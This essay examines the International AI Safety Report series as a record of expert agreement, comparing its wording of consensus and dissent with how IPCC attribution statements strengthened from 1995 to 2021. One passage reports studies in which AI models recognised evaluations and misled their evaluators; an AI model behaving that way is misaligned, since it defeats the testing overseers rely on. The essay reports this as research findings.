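# The International AI Safety Report series as a record of what AI experts agree on

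## What the International AI Safety Report is and who writes it

The International AI Safety Report is a series of scientific assessments of general-purpose AI, meaning AI that can perform a wide variety of tasks. This includes the models behind ChatGPT and other chatbots, but not a program that only plays chess. Each edition reviews research on what these systems can do, what risks they pose and how to reduce those risks. The series' chair is Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist at the Université de Montréal who won the Turing Award, computing's best-known prize. About a hundred experts contribute, and some thirty governments nominate people to comment on the drafts.

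Three long reports appeared between May 2024 and February 2026. They cover many of the same questions, so a reader can compare them to see what AI experts agreed on at each date and whether the agreement grew. Climate scientists have kept a similar record for decades in the reports of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which the UK government cited as an inspiration when it announced the guiding principles of the AI series. But the wording can change between editions even without new research, because the writers may be different, the scope may have narrowed, or someone new may have had a chance to object.

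### From Bletchley Park to the 2026 report

The United Kingdom hosted the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023. On the second day, the countries present, including the United States and China, agreed to support a "State of the Science" report on frontier AI, the most capable models of the time. The founding statement, the UK government's *"State of the Science" Report to Understand Capabilities and Risks* (2023), named Bengio as Chair and set two rules that still hold. The writers summarise existing research instead of producing their own, and they make no policy recommendations.

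The first report was planned as two instalments, both due in 2024. The interim report came out on schedule in May, for the summit in Seoul. The full report was delayed until 29 January 2025, just before the next summit, in Paris.

The report was already a little out of date when it was published, less than two months after writing ended on 5 December 2024. Later that December, OpenAI released test results for a model called o3, which did far better than any earlier model on several hard tests of programming and reasoning. Bengio (2025) added a Chair's note to *International AI Safety Report* asking readers to bear this in mind when they read the risk assessments. The report was supposed to last a year, so short reports called Key Updates were added between editions to keep it current. The first of these, *International AI Safety Report 2025* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025), explains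 that significant changes in AI can happen within months and sometimes weeks.

| Publication | Date | Main subject | Experts | Leads under Bengio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interim report | May 2024 | Capabilities, risks, technical mitigation | 75 | Daniel Privitera, Sören Mindermann |
| 2025 report | 29 January 2025 | The same, at greater length | 96 | Daniel Privitera, Sören Mindermann |
| First Key Update | 15 October 2025 | New capabilities and their risks | – | Stephen Clare, Carina Prunkl |
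| Second Key Update | 25 November 2025 | Safeguards and risk management | – | Stephen Clare, Carina Prunkl |
| 2026 report | 3 February 2026 | "Emerging risks" | over 100 | Stephen Clare, Carina Prunkl |

The 2026 report, which covers evidence from before December 2025, appears to be the latest publication in the series. Australian officials still counted two Key Updates when they revised their page on the series, *Second key update* (2025), on 1 June 2026. Plans for a third edition are less clear. In *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025), the UK government committed to running the secretariat until the participating countries agree on a long-term international home for the series, but it did not name that home or give a date for later editions.

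### Who holds the pen

Under the rules in the UK government's *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety* (2024), the Chair picks the writers and senior advisers, sets the scope and has the final say on the content, "including wording in the final version". The senior advisers are prominent researchers such as Geoffrey Hinton, Stuart Russell and the economist Daron Acemoglu.

Governments take part through the Expert Advisory Panel. Each participating country nominates one member, as do the United Nations, the European Union and (since the 2025 report) the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. Some nominees are academics and others are serving officials. The panel meets at least twice per report and comments on drafts. If members disagree, the Chair and the secretariat look for wording that everyone can accept, and if they fail, the Chair decides. A member who still objects can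 have the objection noted in a footnote or an appendix, and the interim report ends with a short annex of such differing views. These rules covered only the first two publications, but the UK government's *International AI Safety Report* (2024), a notice updated in July 2025, describes much the same arrangement for the second edition.

A team of 33 wrote the 2026 report. Outside specialists read the early drafts. A consolidated draft then went to the panel, the senior advisers, and reviewers from companies and civil society. The writers incorporated comments where they thought it appropriate. Staff at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, ran the secretariat with staff at Mila, the Quebec AI institute where Bengio works.

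Companies and government nominees commented on drafts of the 2025 report, and the writers accepted some of their comments. The UK government has described the report as free of any industry or government influence over its content. That can't be quite right if taken literally, but it probably means that neither group could insist on changes.

A reader can infer from a sentence in the series that a writing team judged it a fair summary of the research after hearing objections, and that Bengio let it stand. The sentence does not prove that thirty governments accept it, because none of them has to approve it, or that 96 or 100 experts do. Every edition carries a disclaimer that the text does not represent the views of the Chair, any individual contributor or any supporting government, though the 2026 version softens this to "does not necessarily represent". In both the interim report and the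 2025 report, the contributors declared that they continued to disagree on several questions, "minor and major". Panel members saw a near-final draft and could put dissent on record, so their silence is some evidence that they agreed, though weaker evidence than a signature would be.

### What changed besides the evidence

Bengio has stayed with the series throughout, but the writing group changed considerably for the 2026 report. All 16 members of the interim report's writing group stayed on for the 2025 report, whereas only 13 of the 33 people who wrote the 2026 report had been in the 2025 group. The previous leads, Privitera and Mindermann, helped plan the 2026 edition and then handed over to Clare, an independent researcher, and Prunkl, of the French research institute Inria. A new team will phrase an old judgment in its own way, so a small change in wording between 2025 and 2026 is weak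 evidence that anyone changed their mind.

AI companies had no input into the interim report. The acknowledgements in Bengio (2024), *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI*, thank five British organisations and three academics but no AI developer, although Japan's nominee to the panel came from Sony. Companies have reviewed drafts since the 2025 report. Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft reviewed both the 2025 and 2026 reports. OpenAI joined them for 2026, while Zhipu, the only Chinese developer on the 2025 list, is not on the 2026 list. Companies know things about their own models that outsiders do not, so their comments probably made the text more accurate, but they also have an interest in how it describes their safeguards. No public record shows which comments the writers accepted.

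Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) narrowed the report's scope to "emerging risks", which they define as risks that arise at the frontier of AI capabilities. A footnote lists "bias, environmental impacts, privacy, and copyright" among the issues left out. The 2026 edition also dropped the sections on market concentration and the global divide in AI research, and added one on human autonomy. Bengio writes in the foreword that they narrowed the scope because careful analysis is most useful where uncertainty is high, and because other bodies, such as a new UN scientific panel on AI, can cover the broader ground. The absence of a chapter on bias in 2026 is therefore not evidence that experts worry less about bias. All three editions cover the pace of AI progress, loss of control (AI systems operating outside anyone's control, with no clear path to regaining it), biological and cyber attacks,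 effects on jobs, and safeguards, so these are the topics that can be compared across the series.

Then there is the United States. The 2025 panel had members from thirty countries, including Saif M. Khan of the US Department of Commerce. Bengio, Clare and Prunkl (2026), in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, count 29 nations, and a comparison of the two lists shows that the United States is the only country to have left. (The 2026 report speaks of "over 30 countries and international organisations", which is correct once the UN, the EU and the OECD are in the total.)

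The US seems to have withdrawn late. The UK government's *International AI Safety Report* panel page of 4 July 2025 still listed Abby Warren, a Commerce Department lawyer, as the US member. The second Key Update, published on 25 November (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025, *International AI Safety Report*), still gave the number of countries as thirty. When the 2026 report came out, Bengio said the US had commented on earlier versions but declined to sign the final one. The reason is unclear, and the Commerce Department did not respond to a request for comment. The US had left the Paris climate agreement and the World Health Organization only the month before, so the refusal may have had little to do with the report's text.

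The absence of the United States probably made little difference to the report's wording, since panel members have no veto and the American government had already sent in its comments. American researchers still wrote parts of the report, and the big American developers still reviewed it. But the absence weakens the report's standing, because the country that is home to most of the leading AI developers no longer backs the assessment of what those developers are building.

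### The evidence dilemma

Bengio and colleagues present the 2026 report as a way to help with what they call the evidence dilemma. AI systems gain abilities quickly, while evidence about their risks emerges slowly and is difficult to assess. Governments that act early may entrench measures that do not work, but waiting for conclusive data may leave people exposed to serious harm. The UN panel, which Bengio co-chairs, described the same dilemma in July 2026, according to Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026).

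In 2025, several AI companies tested new models and could not rule out that the models would give novices meaningful help in making biological weapons. The companies released them with extra safeguards, without waiting to find out whether the danger was real.

Anyone using the series to help make such a choice needs to distinguish between how much evidence there is for a claim, how many experts agree with it, and how probable it is. For example, the evidence about fair coins is abundant and nobody disputes it, yet the probability of heads is one half. Someone who knows nothing about a question might also give a probability of one half, but with no evidence behind it.

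In the biological weapons case, "could not rule out" is a statement about the evidence and does not mean "likely." It would be true whether the chance of meaningful help to a novice were one in a hundred or one in two.

How much experts agree about an outcome is also different from how likely they think it is. In the interim report, Bengio wrote that some experts thought a slowdown in AI progress was by far the most likely outcome, while others thought extremely rapid progress was possible or likely. If, for example, half the experts put the chance of a slowdown at 90% and the other half put it at 10%, the average would be 50%, which none of them believes.

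Evidence of a behaviour can also grow without settling how likely it is to cause harm. In October 2025 Bengio and colleagues wrote of a "small number of studies", mostly in laboratories, in which AI models recognised that they were being tested and misled their evaluators. Four months later, in the 2026 report, they wrote that it had become more common for models to distinguish tests from real use. These findings don't establish how likely such a model is to do serious damage in the real world, and more studies could lower that estimate as well as raise it.

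The 2024 principles cover two of the three. They require the writers to state where experts agree, explain where and why experts disagree, and acknowledge the limits of the evidence the report cites. They do not require the writers to say how probable anything is. For the 2026 report, the writers went somewhat beyond these requirements by drawing on forecasts and scenarios from the OECD and the Forecasting Research Institute, a group that studies how well people predict events.

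## How the IPCC's statement on human influence grew stronger from 1995 to 2021

Two United Nations agencies founded the IPCC in 1988 to assess climate research for governments. Like Bengio's team, its authors summarise published work and do no new research. They produce a full assessment every five to eight years, and the part on physical science comes with a short summary for policymakers. Since 1995 each of these summaries has contained an attribution statement, a sentence on how far human activity has caused the observed warming.

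In 1990 the IPCC was not ready to make a statement on human influence. Its report that year said "unequivocal detection" was "not likely for a decade or more" (quoted by the reference publisher EBSCO). The 1995 report described a discernible human influence on the climate, and each later report used a stronger word.

| Year | Key word | What the sentence is about | Published probability |
|---|---|---|---|
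| 1995 | "discernible" | A human influence on global climate | None |
| 2001 | "likely" | Greenhouse gases caused most of the warming of the last 50 years | Above 66% |
| 2007 | "very likely" | Greenhouse gases caused most of the warming since the mid-20th century | Above 90% |
| 2013 | "extremely likely" | Human influence was the dominant cause of the warming since the mid-20th century | Above 95% |
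| 2021 | "unequivocal" | Human influence has warmed the atmosphere, ocean and land | None (a statement of fact) |

### How governments settled on "discernible"

Government delegates approve each IPCC summary line by line, with scientists in the room who can object if a change doesn't fit the underlying chapters. Before the 2021 meeting, three drafts of the full report had received more than 70,000 comments, according to Carbon Brief (2021), and the delegates then spent two weeks on the summary alone. The final text had the backing of 195 member governments, according to Nuclear Engineering International (2021). The AI series has no line-by-line government approval. An IPCC summary carries more political weight because oil-exporting countries could have blocked any sentence in it, though they could also have weakened it.

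The 1995 statement came out of a meeting of this kind in Madrid. The historian Spencer Weart describes how the British delegate suggested a word to Bert Bolin, the IPCC's chairman, who then made a final proposal: "The balance of evidence suggests that there is a discernible human influence on global ..." The exhausted delegates applauded, and the Saudis did not object. The claim was modest, since a discernible influence can still be quite faint. In the same paragraph, the IPCC's 1995 *Summary for Policymakers* warned that the human signal was "still emerging from the noise of natural variability" and that scientists could not yet measure it well.

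In June 1996 the physicist Frederick Seitz, a former president of the US National Academy of Sciences, wrote in the *Wall Street Journal* that someone had removed expressions of doubt from the attribution chapter after governments had accepted it. Ben Santer, the chapter's lead author, had revised it after the Madrid meeting, but he replied that the changes answered comments from governments and reviewers, as the IPCC's rules required, and that the chapter still discussed the uncertainties at length. Bolin defended the sentence on human influence before climate negotiators that July. Governments had agreed on it "after an extensive discussion and very careful consideration", according to the IPCC's *Summary of the opening statement at UNFCCC COP-2, Geneva July 1996* (1996).

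Seitz was right that the chapter changed, but the charge that the IPCC had overstated the science looks weaker now, because later authors had much more data and reached stronger conclusions. Still, it is hard to know how sure the scientists were in 1995. "Discernible" had no published definition, and the delegates chose it partly because they could all accept it.

### What the words commit an author to

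Richard Moss and Stephen Schneider wrote the IPCC's first common guidance on uncertainty in 2000, and the 2001 summary gave the terms numerical meanings. This is called calibrated language, because readers can look up the probability each term stands for. "Likely" meant a probability above 66% and "very likely" a probability above 90%. "Extremely likely", above 95%, came into use in 2007. In 2001 the bands also had upper limits, so "likely" stopped at 90%. Since then it has extended to 100%, so anything "very likely" is also "likely".

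*Guidance Note for Lead Authors of the IPCC Fifth Assessment Report* (Mastrandrea, Field and colleagues, 2010) sets out the version that authors used in 2013 and 2021. It has a second scale, for confidence. A team first rates the evidence for a finding as limited, medium or robust, based on its type, amount, quality and consistency. It then rates the agreement as low, medium or high. The team uses both ratings to judge its confidence on five levels, from "very low" to "very high". If the evidence is limited and agreement is low, the team reports only those two ratings, without a confidence level.

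Confidence describes how solid the basis for a finding is, not how probable the finding is, and authors should attach a likelihood only if their confidence is high or very high. The 2021 summary says it is very likely that human influence contributed to surface melting in Greenland over the previous two decades. For the loss of ice in Antarctica, it reports only limited evidence of human influence, with medium agreement, and gives no probability.

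Mastrandrea and colleagues also forbid authors to write "about as likely as not" (33 to 66%) when they simply don't know.

The IPCC's confidence scale used to have both words and numbers. The IPCC dropped the numbers after the InterAcademy Council, a body of national science academies, objected in a 2010 review to using the scale to assign subjective probabilities to vaguely defined outcomes. *Annex A* (2017), the IPCC's comparison of its old and new guidance, explains that a purely verbal scale prevents readers from mistaking confidence for probability.

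The steps between the likelihood words are easier to compare as odds than as percentages. A probability of about 67% means odds of 2 to 1. The rule for updating odds on new evidence is

new odds = old odds × (probability of the evidence if the claim is true ÷ probability of the evidence if it is false)

The threshold for "likely" is odds of 2 to 1. Evidence that is 4.5 times likelier if the claim is true raises those odds to 9 to 1, or 90%, the threshold for "very likely". Further evidence that is about 2.1 times likelier if the claim is true raises them to 19 to 1, or 95%, the threshold for "extremely likely". Because 2.1 × 2.1 is about 4.5, moving from the "likely" threshold to the "very likely" threshold takes roughly twice as much evidence as moving from there to the "extremely likely" threshold.

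IPCC authors chose each word by judging the research, not by doing this arithmetic, which shows only the least that each word commits them to. A small change of mind could also change the word. Going from 89% to 91% multiplies the odds by only 1.25, but it crosses the line into "very likely".

### The claim changed as well as the word

The IPCC's 1995 statement was about whether humans had any influence on the climate. In 2001 the IPCC wrote that greenhouse gases had caused "most of the observed warming over the last 50 years". The IPCC's *The Basis from which We Begin* (2007) called this "a much stronger conclusion" because it was about how much people had contributed, not just whether their influence could be detected.

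The 2007 statement is the easiest to compare with the one before it. The IPCC's *Understanding and Attributing Climate Change* (2007) prints the 2001 sentence next to its own and describes the new one as "an advance". Both sentences attribute most of the warming over nearly the same period to greenhouse gases, and the only clear change is in the likelihood.

The IPCC's *Summary for Policymakers* (2013) widened the cause from greenhouse gases to human influence as a whole. This mattered because people also emit aerosols, fine particles that mostly cool the planet. The summary estimates that greenhouse gases likely caused 0.5 to 1.3°C of warming between 1951 and 2010, and other human factors anything from 0.6°C of cooling to 0.1°C of warming. The planet warmed by about 0.6 to 0.7°C over that period. The summary's best estimate is that people caused roughly all of this warming, but the claim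 it calls "extremely likely" is that they caused more than half.

The IPCC's *Climate Change 2021* (2021) states, "It is unequivocal that human influence has warmed the atmosphere, ocean and land." By itself, this is a weaker claim than the one from 2013, since it would be true even if people had caused only a tenth of the warming. It answers the 1995 question of whether there is any human influence, which the 2013 report had already answered with the word "clear". The 2021 report also estimates that people probably caused between 0.8 and 1.3°C of warming from the late nineteenth century to 2010–2019, with a best estimate of 1.07°C. The observed warming was 1.06°C.

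The guidance allows authors to state a finding as fact, without qualifiers, when the evidence is overwhelming. The 2013 report used "unequivocal", which is not a term on the likelihood scale, for the warming itself, and the 2021 report used it for human influence on the warming. Carbon Brief's *IPCC*, which compares the two summaries, quotes Ed Hawkins, one of the authors, telling reporters that the 2021 finding was "a statement of fact" to which every government had agreed.

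A reader can trace the IPCC's growing confidence by comparing the 1995 and 2021 reports on whether people have influenced the climate, and the 2001, 2007 and 2013 reports on whether people caused most of the warming. Ranking the wording of all five reports on one scale would mix up the two questions.

### What changed in the evidence

Temperatures rise and fall naturally because of volcanoes, changes in the sun and the exchange of heat between ocean and air. To attribute warming to people, researchers have to show that these causes cannot explain it and that human emissions can.

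Researchers identify the causes of warming mainly through fingerprint studies, which rely on each cause leaving its own pattern. Greenhouse gases warm the lower atmosphere and cool the stratosphere above it, whereas a brighter sun would warm both. Researchers use a climate model to work out the pattern for each cause and then look for it in the measurements. Before the 1995 report, they had mostly compared global averages, which several causes could produce. The report lists the shift to patterns among the main advances since 1990, along with new simulations of natural variability and models that included the cooling effect of sulphate aerosols. The match between models and measurements was growing over time, as expected if the human signal was getting stronger, and was very unlikely to result from the climate's internal fluctuations alone.

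By 2001 researchers had repeated the exercise with several models and found that the sun and volcanoes might have contributed to the warming early in the twentieth century but could not account for the warming after 1950. The models' estimates of natural variability were quite uncertain, so they also tested their results with the variance doubled. Even then, natural variability was unlikely to be large enough to hide the human signal. The researchers could not pin down the effect of aerosols, which is probably part of the reason the IPCC went no further than "likely".

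The 2007 report drew on longer temperature records and many more simulations. It compared 58 runs of 14 models that included both human and natural causes with 19 runs of five models that included only natural ones. Only the runs that included human causes reproduced the pattern of warming and how it changed over time. The report's attribution chapter, IPCC (2007), adds that the sun and volcanoes alone would probably have cooled the planet over the previous fifty years.

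Surface warming slowed to about 0.05°C per decade between 1998 and 2012, compared with 0.12°C per decade since 1951. The IPCC's 2013 report included these figures in its summary and also raised its attribution statement to "extremely likely". That statement covered about sixty years, and a fifteen-year trend that begins with a strong El Niño (a natural warm spell in the Pacific) is weak evidence about so long a period. The report attributed the slowdown in roughly equal parts to natural variability and to a weaker push toward warming, caused by volcanoes and the solar cycle. It expressed medium confidence in this explanation but low confidence in estimates of how much the weaker push had contributed.

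### Criticisms of the language

Michael Oppenheimer and colleagues argued in 2007 that consensus can hide extreme outcomes, using the IPCC's new projections of sea-level rise as their example. The projected ranges left out the possibility that ice sheets would start to flow much faster, because the models of the time could not represent it well. The IPCC mentioned the omission, but a planner who looked only at the numbers would have missed the most dangerous possibility.

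The 2010 guidance by Mastrandrea and colleagues partly addressed this. It told authors to report the unlikely outcomes at either end of a distribution, because these may matter most when the damage would be large or irreversible. The effect is visible in the estimates of climate sensitivity, the eventual warming from a doubling of carbon dioxide. The 2007 report stated that values substantially above 4.5°C could not be excluded. The 2013 report called values above 6°C very unlikely, with medium confidence, which is more useful to someone planning for the worst.

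The guidance also warns that groups tend to converge on a view and become overconfident in it, and that they can stay too close to the previous report's figures. The second risk is especially high in a series that revisits the same sentence every few years, because everyone involved knows what the last report said. The guidance suggests that authors write down their own estimates before any discussion.

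Other critics think the IPCC is too cautious. Keynyn Brysse and colleagues argued in 2013 that climate scientists lean towards the less dramatic conclusion, and pointed to past projections that later measurements had exceeded. Herrando-Pérez (2019) argues that openness about uncertainty makes the IPCC's reporting conservative. The 2013 attribution statement partly supports these critics, since its best-known probability was for the claim that humans had caused more than half of the warming, when the best estimate was that they had caused nearly all of it. But someone who reports only what is almost certain will always sound cautious, and a stronger statement might not have withstood criticism or won the delegates' approval. The IPCC's errors also don't all run in one direction, and the 2013 report noted that some models may have overestimated the response to greenhouse gases.

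In 2009 David Budescu and colleagues published an experiment in which volunteers read sentences from the IPCC's 2007 report and estimated the probabilities the IPCC had in mind. Their estimates were too close to 50%, and they took "very likely" to mean much less than 90%, even when they had the IPCC's definitions in front of them. They did better when the numbers appeared next to the words.

A year later, the InterAcademy Council recommended using numbers as well as words. The IPCC now prints its scale in a footnote to each summary, but most sentences still contain only the words. Based on Budescu's result, a footnote is probably not enough.

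Better wording might also help. Ho (2017) describes tests in climate science and intelligence analysis in which scales based on evidence of how people understand the terms worked better than the official ones. Future Earth's *Medium confusion* criticizes the number of overlapping scales, on which a finding can have medium evidence, medium agreement or medium confidence. But a new scale would make the next report harder to compare with earlier ones.

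### What makes the reports a cumulative record

A cumulative record first needs a proposition that each report revisits. The IPCC has asked in every report since 1995 how far people have changed the climate, and in 2001 and 2007 it used almost the same words. If it had picked whatever was most interesting each time, readers would have five good summaries but couldn't tell whether anyone had become more certain.

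The second feature is a fixed scale. The IPCC has changed its confidence levels, but its threshold for "very likely" has been 90% since 2001. Readers can therefore tell that the 2007 report expressed more certainty than the 2001 report, rather than just using stronger language.

The third is what the guidance calls a traceable account. Authors must describe in the chapters how they weighed the evidence and agreement behind each key finding, and references in curly brackets in the summary point to these descriptions. Anyone who doubts the word "extremely" can check whether the studies justify it.

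IPCC reports compare their findings with those of the previous report and explain the differences. The 2021 report raised the estimate of how much the planet had warmed and split the increase into two parts. About 0.19°C was further warming since 2003–2012. Roughly another 0.1°C came from better methods and data, and the report stated that this part was not additional physical warming. Under a table of extreme weather, the 2013 summary warned that direct comparison with earlier reports was difficult, partly because the guidance on uncertainty had changed.

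A record of this kind can also show experts becoming less sure. In 2007 the IPCC gave a likely range of 2 to 4.5°C for climate sensitivity, with a best estimate of about 3°C. In 2013 it lowered the bottom of the range to 1.5°C and gave no best estimate, because lines of evidence gave different values. It stated both changes in the summary, next to findings it had become more confident about.

The authors can provide all four features themselves, without line-by-line approval by governments, so people who propose an IPCC for AI could have these features without the two weeks of negotiation.

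## How the reports word agreement and record dissent

The International AI Safety Reports use everyday phrases such as "broad consensus", "some experts" and "no strong evidence", and nobody has published definitions of them. The IPCC, by contrast, defines "very likely" as a probability above 90%.

Under the UK government's 2024 principles, the writers should state clearly where expert consensus exists. The principles don't specify how large a majority makes a consensus, which experts count, or how the writers should find out what those experts think. In the introductions to the first two editions, the writers list six marks of a good source, such as describing its methods clearly and discussing objections in good faith, but they give no criteria for a consensus. The interim report's glossary doesn't define "consensus" or "expert".

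### What the phrases measure

Some of the phrases describe how many experts agree, and others describe how strong the evidence is. IPCC reports rate agreement and evidence separately, while the International AI Safety Reports often give only one of the two.

In the interim report, Bengio wrote that there was "no strong evidence" that the AI systems of the time could help people make biological weapons. This could mean that researchers had studied the question hard and found little, or that they had barely studied it. The sentences that follow suggest the latter was closer to the truth, since few studies existed and hardly anyone had assessed large-scale future threats.

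In the 2025 report, "well established" means that a harm happens, however rarely. Bengio lists scams, biased outputs and privacy violations among the well-established harms, but adds later in the summary that researchers had found no evidence of widespread privacy violations. A minister who took "well established" to mean "common" would misread the evidence on privacy. The 2026 wording is clearer. Bengio and colleagues write that harms from the use of AI-generated content for crime are well documented, but that systematic data on how common and how severe they are remains limited.

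The reports also use the word "likely", which in an IPCC report means a probability above 66%. They use it in the claim that risk management will likely fail to prevent some AI-related incidents. That is close to certain, since incidents already happen, so "likely" seems to be just a polite hedge. But they also use it in the forecast that AI will automate a wide range of cognitive tasks, where a probability would be useful.

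### What the experts agree on

The table shows how often some of these phrases appear in the opening summary of each edition, from "About this report" to the end of the executive summary, excluding the 2025 Chair's note.

| Phrase | Interim report | 2025 report | 2026 report |
|---|---|---|---|
| "consensus" | 4 | 5 | 0 |
| "some experts" | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| "experts disagree" | 2 | 3 | 0 |
| "many economists" | 1 | 1 | 0 |
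| "economists disagree" | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| "well established", "well-evidenced" or "well-documented" | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| "no strong evidence" | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The interim summary uses the word "consensus" four times, but only once to report an agreement about AI: that the systems of the time lacked the capabilities to escape human control. The other three uses appear in a hope of moving towards consensus, a description of the report's purpose, and a statement that there is no consensus on how to predict progress. The summary also reports "broad expert agreement" that understanding AI better should be a priority.

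The 2025 summary has three real statements of agreement. The first repeats the judgment on loss of control. The second is that progress would be helpful on six research questions, including how AI models work internally and how to measure their capabilities. In the third, researchers had come to agree that open-weight models, which anyone can download, should be judged by their "marginal" risk, meaning how much a model's release adds to existing dangers. This is an agreement about how to measure a risk, which people can accept whether they think the risk is tiny or enormous.

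Neither summary contains a consensus about what will happen. Bengio states in the interim report's conclusion that experts did not agree on how likely the worst outcomes were or when they might occur.

According to the interim report's chapter on capabilities, most experts agreed that AI could help programmers, hold a fluent conversation and solve textbook problems in mathematics and science. Most also agreed that it could not do useful household tasks as a robot, reliably avoid false statements or develop entirely novel complex ideas.

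It makes sense that experts agree mostly on what current systems can do and on the need for more research. Anyone with access to a system can test what it does today, and researchers can agree that more research would help without conceding any disputed point. But governments mostly want to know about the future, and they can learn very little about it from what the reports call "consensus."

Agreement about the present can also go out of date quickly. In May 2024 Bengio reported a "general consensus" that AI fell short of human-level reasoning, but noted in the same paragraph that experts disputed how far it reasoned at all. In July 2025 several models reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad, solving five of the six problems. That October, in the first Key Update, Bengio and colleagues described a debate over how far such results reflected genuine reasoning, and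 cited a finding that scores could fall by as much as 65% when testers rephrased the questions. The dispute was still open, but the results in mathematics had made the 2024 consensus harder to state without qualification.

Experts can also agree and be wrong. In the Chair's note to the 2025 report, Bengio wrote that OpenAI's o3 model had made a breakthrough on a test of abstract reasoning that "many experts, including myself" had until recently thought was out of reach. If many experts misjudged a result that was only months away, even a real consensus about the next decade deserves some caution.

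The word "consensus" no longer appears in the summary in 2026, and that year's introduction doesn't contain it either. The 2026 summary is about two-thirds as long as the interim one, but at the same rate it would still have contained the word two or three times, so length explains only part of the drop.

A writer may drop the word "consensus" because a claim has become more secure. In the introduction to the interim report, Bengio wrote of a "broad scientific consensus" that AI had progressed rapidly on many tasks over the previous five years. In 2025 he stated much the same thing as fact. The 2026 report did this with the judgment that current systems cannot escape human control. The IPCC similarly presented human influence on the climate as fact in 2021.

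But most of the drop probably comes from the new writing team, who prefer to describe the evidence directly. They explain in their introduction that some risks, such as harms from AI-generated media, now have robust empirical evidence, while others rest on modelling, laboratory studies and theory. Bengio had asked for something similar in 2024, when he wrote that the next report should be more explicit about how compelling particular studies are. However, readers of the 2026 summary learn less about whether experts agree.

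The 2026 introduction contains one majority view of the future: "most experts expect that AI will continue to improve". This claim is very weak because it would be true even if AI improved slowly for the rest of the decade. Many of the experts who disagreed about the pace of progress in 2024 could therefore have accepted it.

### How the contributors describe themselves

In 2024 and 2025 the contributors declared that they "continue to disagree on several questions, minor and major". The 2026 wording is that they "differ on some points". This change doesn't show that agreement has grown, because the two sentences don't answer the same question and so can't be compared word for word.

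The earlier introductions also contain a milder sentence, in which the contributors wrote that their "individual views sometimes differ" but that they were all convinced of the need for constructive discussion of AI. The 2026 sentence reworks this one, keeping the clause about constructive discussion, and is about as mild.

The stronger sentence, however, is gone, along with the hope of consensus that followed it. In the 2026 foreword, Bengio gives the aim as a "shared understanding", which people can have while they disagree. The UK government had set the same aim in its 2024 principles. Ministers sometimes wanted more. In their foreword to the 2025 report, the British and French ministers promised to keep up the effort to "drive global scientific consensus".

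Because the writing team was mostly new in 2026, comparing the two sentences can't show that anyone changed their mind, though the contributors may have settled some of their major disagreements during 2025. The 2025 sentence describes the disagreement in the first person ("we, the experts contributing to this report"), while the 2026 sentence refers to the contributors in the third person.

The change in the disclaimer from "does not represent" to "does not necessarily represent" means even less. Bengio and the writing team made it in the second Key Update, six weeks after the first, and kept it for the 2026 report. The old wording was odd if taken literally, because Bengio has the final say on every sentence and presumably agrees with most of them. The new wording is more accurate because it leaves open whether a given contributor agrees, but it isn't evidence that more contributors do.

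According to its disclaimer, the *Preliminary Report* (2026) of the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on Artificial Intelligence represents "a broad consensus among its members", although no member has to endorse every point. A reader can therefore assume that each panel member accepts most of the text, whereas a contributor to the International AI Safety Report could reject half a chapter and still be listed.

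### The two notes from Ireland

The annex to the interim report, "Differing views", was for members of the Expert Advisory Panel who still objected after talks on the wording. Only one of the 32 members used it. Ireland's nominee, Ciarán Seoighe of Science Foundation Ireland, contributed both notes.

In the first note, Seoighe objected that the general tone was "excessively negative". The report did mention that the future of AI was open, but he thought its language could make readers think the outlook was bleak whatever anyone did, and that policymakers might then take less notice of the report. In the second, he asked for future editions to assess how generative AI affects education, democratic processes and the information people rely on, and to include the range of regulatory approaches that could reduce the risks. He also called the lack of material on human rights assessments a significant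 omission.

Neither note disputes a scientific finding, so the annex is poor evidence of what scientists disagreed about. The other 31 panel members published no objection, even though the contributors as a group declared major disagreements in the same document. This is probably because only panel members could add a note. A writer or senior adviser who thought the risks overstated could only press for a sentence about what "some experts" think. A panel member who won a change of wording during the talks no longer needed a note, and a serving official might hesitate to dissent publicly under their own name.

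The first note may have influenced the 2025 report. Under a key finding headed "AI does not happen to us", Bengio acknowledges that uncertainty about AI can evoke fatalism, then insists that the decisions of societies and governments will determine what happens. The interim report had made the point about decisions, but its summary did not warn about fatalism. The 2025 report also opens with a longer passage on the benefits of AI.

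Seoighe had less success with the second note. The contents page of the 2025 report lists no section on human rights. In the narrower 2026 report, Bengio and colleagues name human rights among the broader concerns that other assessments consider.

Neither later edition lists an annex of differing views, although the procedure does not seem to have changed. The UK government (2025) stated that the 2025 report followed the agreed principles and procedures. Under the UK government's notice about the panel, members could still record dissent in July 2025, and the only change in the notice's log is a new list of members. The original principles called for a review before any further reports, but the government does not appear to have published a revised version. Probably no member asked for an annex note in 2025 or 2026.

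The most important dissent so far came from the United States, which commented on drafts of the 2026 report and then declined to back it. A note in an annex would have shown what, if anything, the United States objected to in the text.

Since the first Key Update, each list of contributors has come with a statement that the panel "provided technical feedback only" and does not endorse any policy or regulatory approach. In 2024 Bengio had also thanked the panel for shaping the report's scope. A complaint about tone, like Seoighe's, would hardly count as technical feedback. The statement is probably meant to reassure governments that nominating an expert does not commit them to anything. It was already there in October 2025, when the count of countries was still thirty, so it is probably not a response to the American withdrawal.

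Dissent is also easy to miss in an annex. Seoighe's notes are on page 86 of the interim report, where few ministers probably saw them. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI Input* (2025) proposed that an advisory council review the UN panel's annual report and add dissenting opinions as footnotes. The AI Safety Report's rules also allow footnotes, which would be more useful than an annex because readers would see each objection next to the sentence it disputes.

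### How many experts are "some"?

In his foreword to the interim report, Bengio argued that dissecting the differences between experts leads to better-informed policy. The report does this best where it explains why researchers disagree about large-scale risks. Their views often differ, he wrote, because they have different expectations about what society will do to limit the risks, how well those steps will work and how fast AI will advance. This explanation is useful to ministers because part of the disagreement is about how they will act.

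A report limited to points of agreement would also have contained little about the future, and it would have left out the most severe risks because they are disputed. Oppenheimer and colleagues had similarly criticized the IPCC for excluding the faster flow of ice sheets from its sea-level projections. And a report that openly describes several views can keep contributors who would refuse to sign a compromise.

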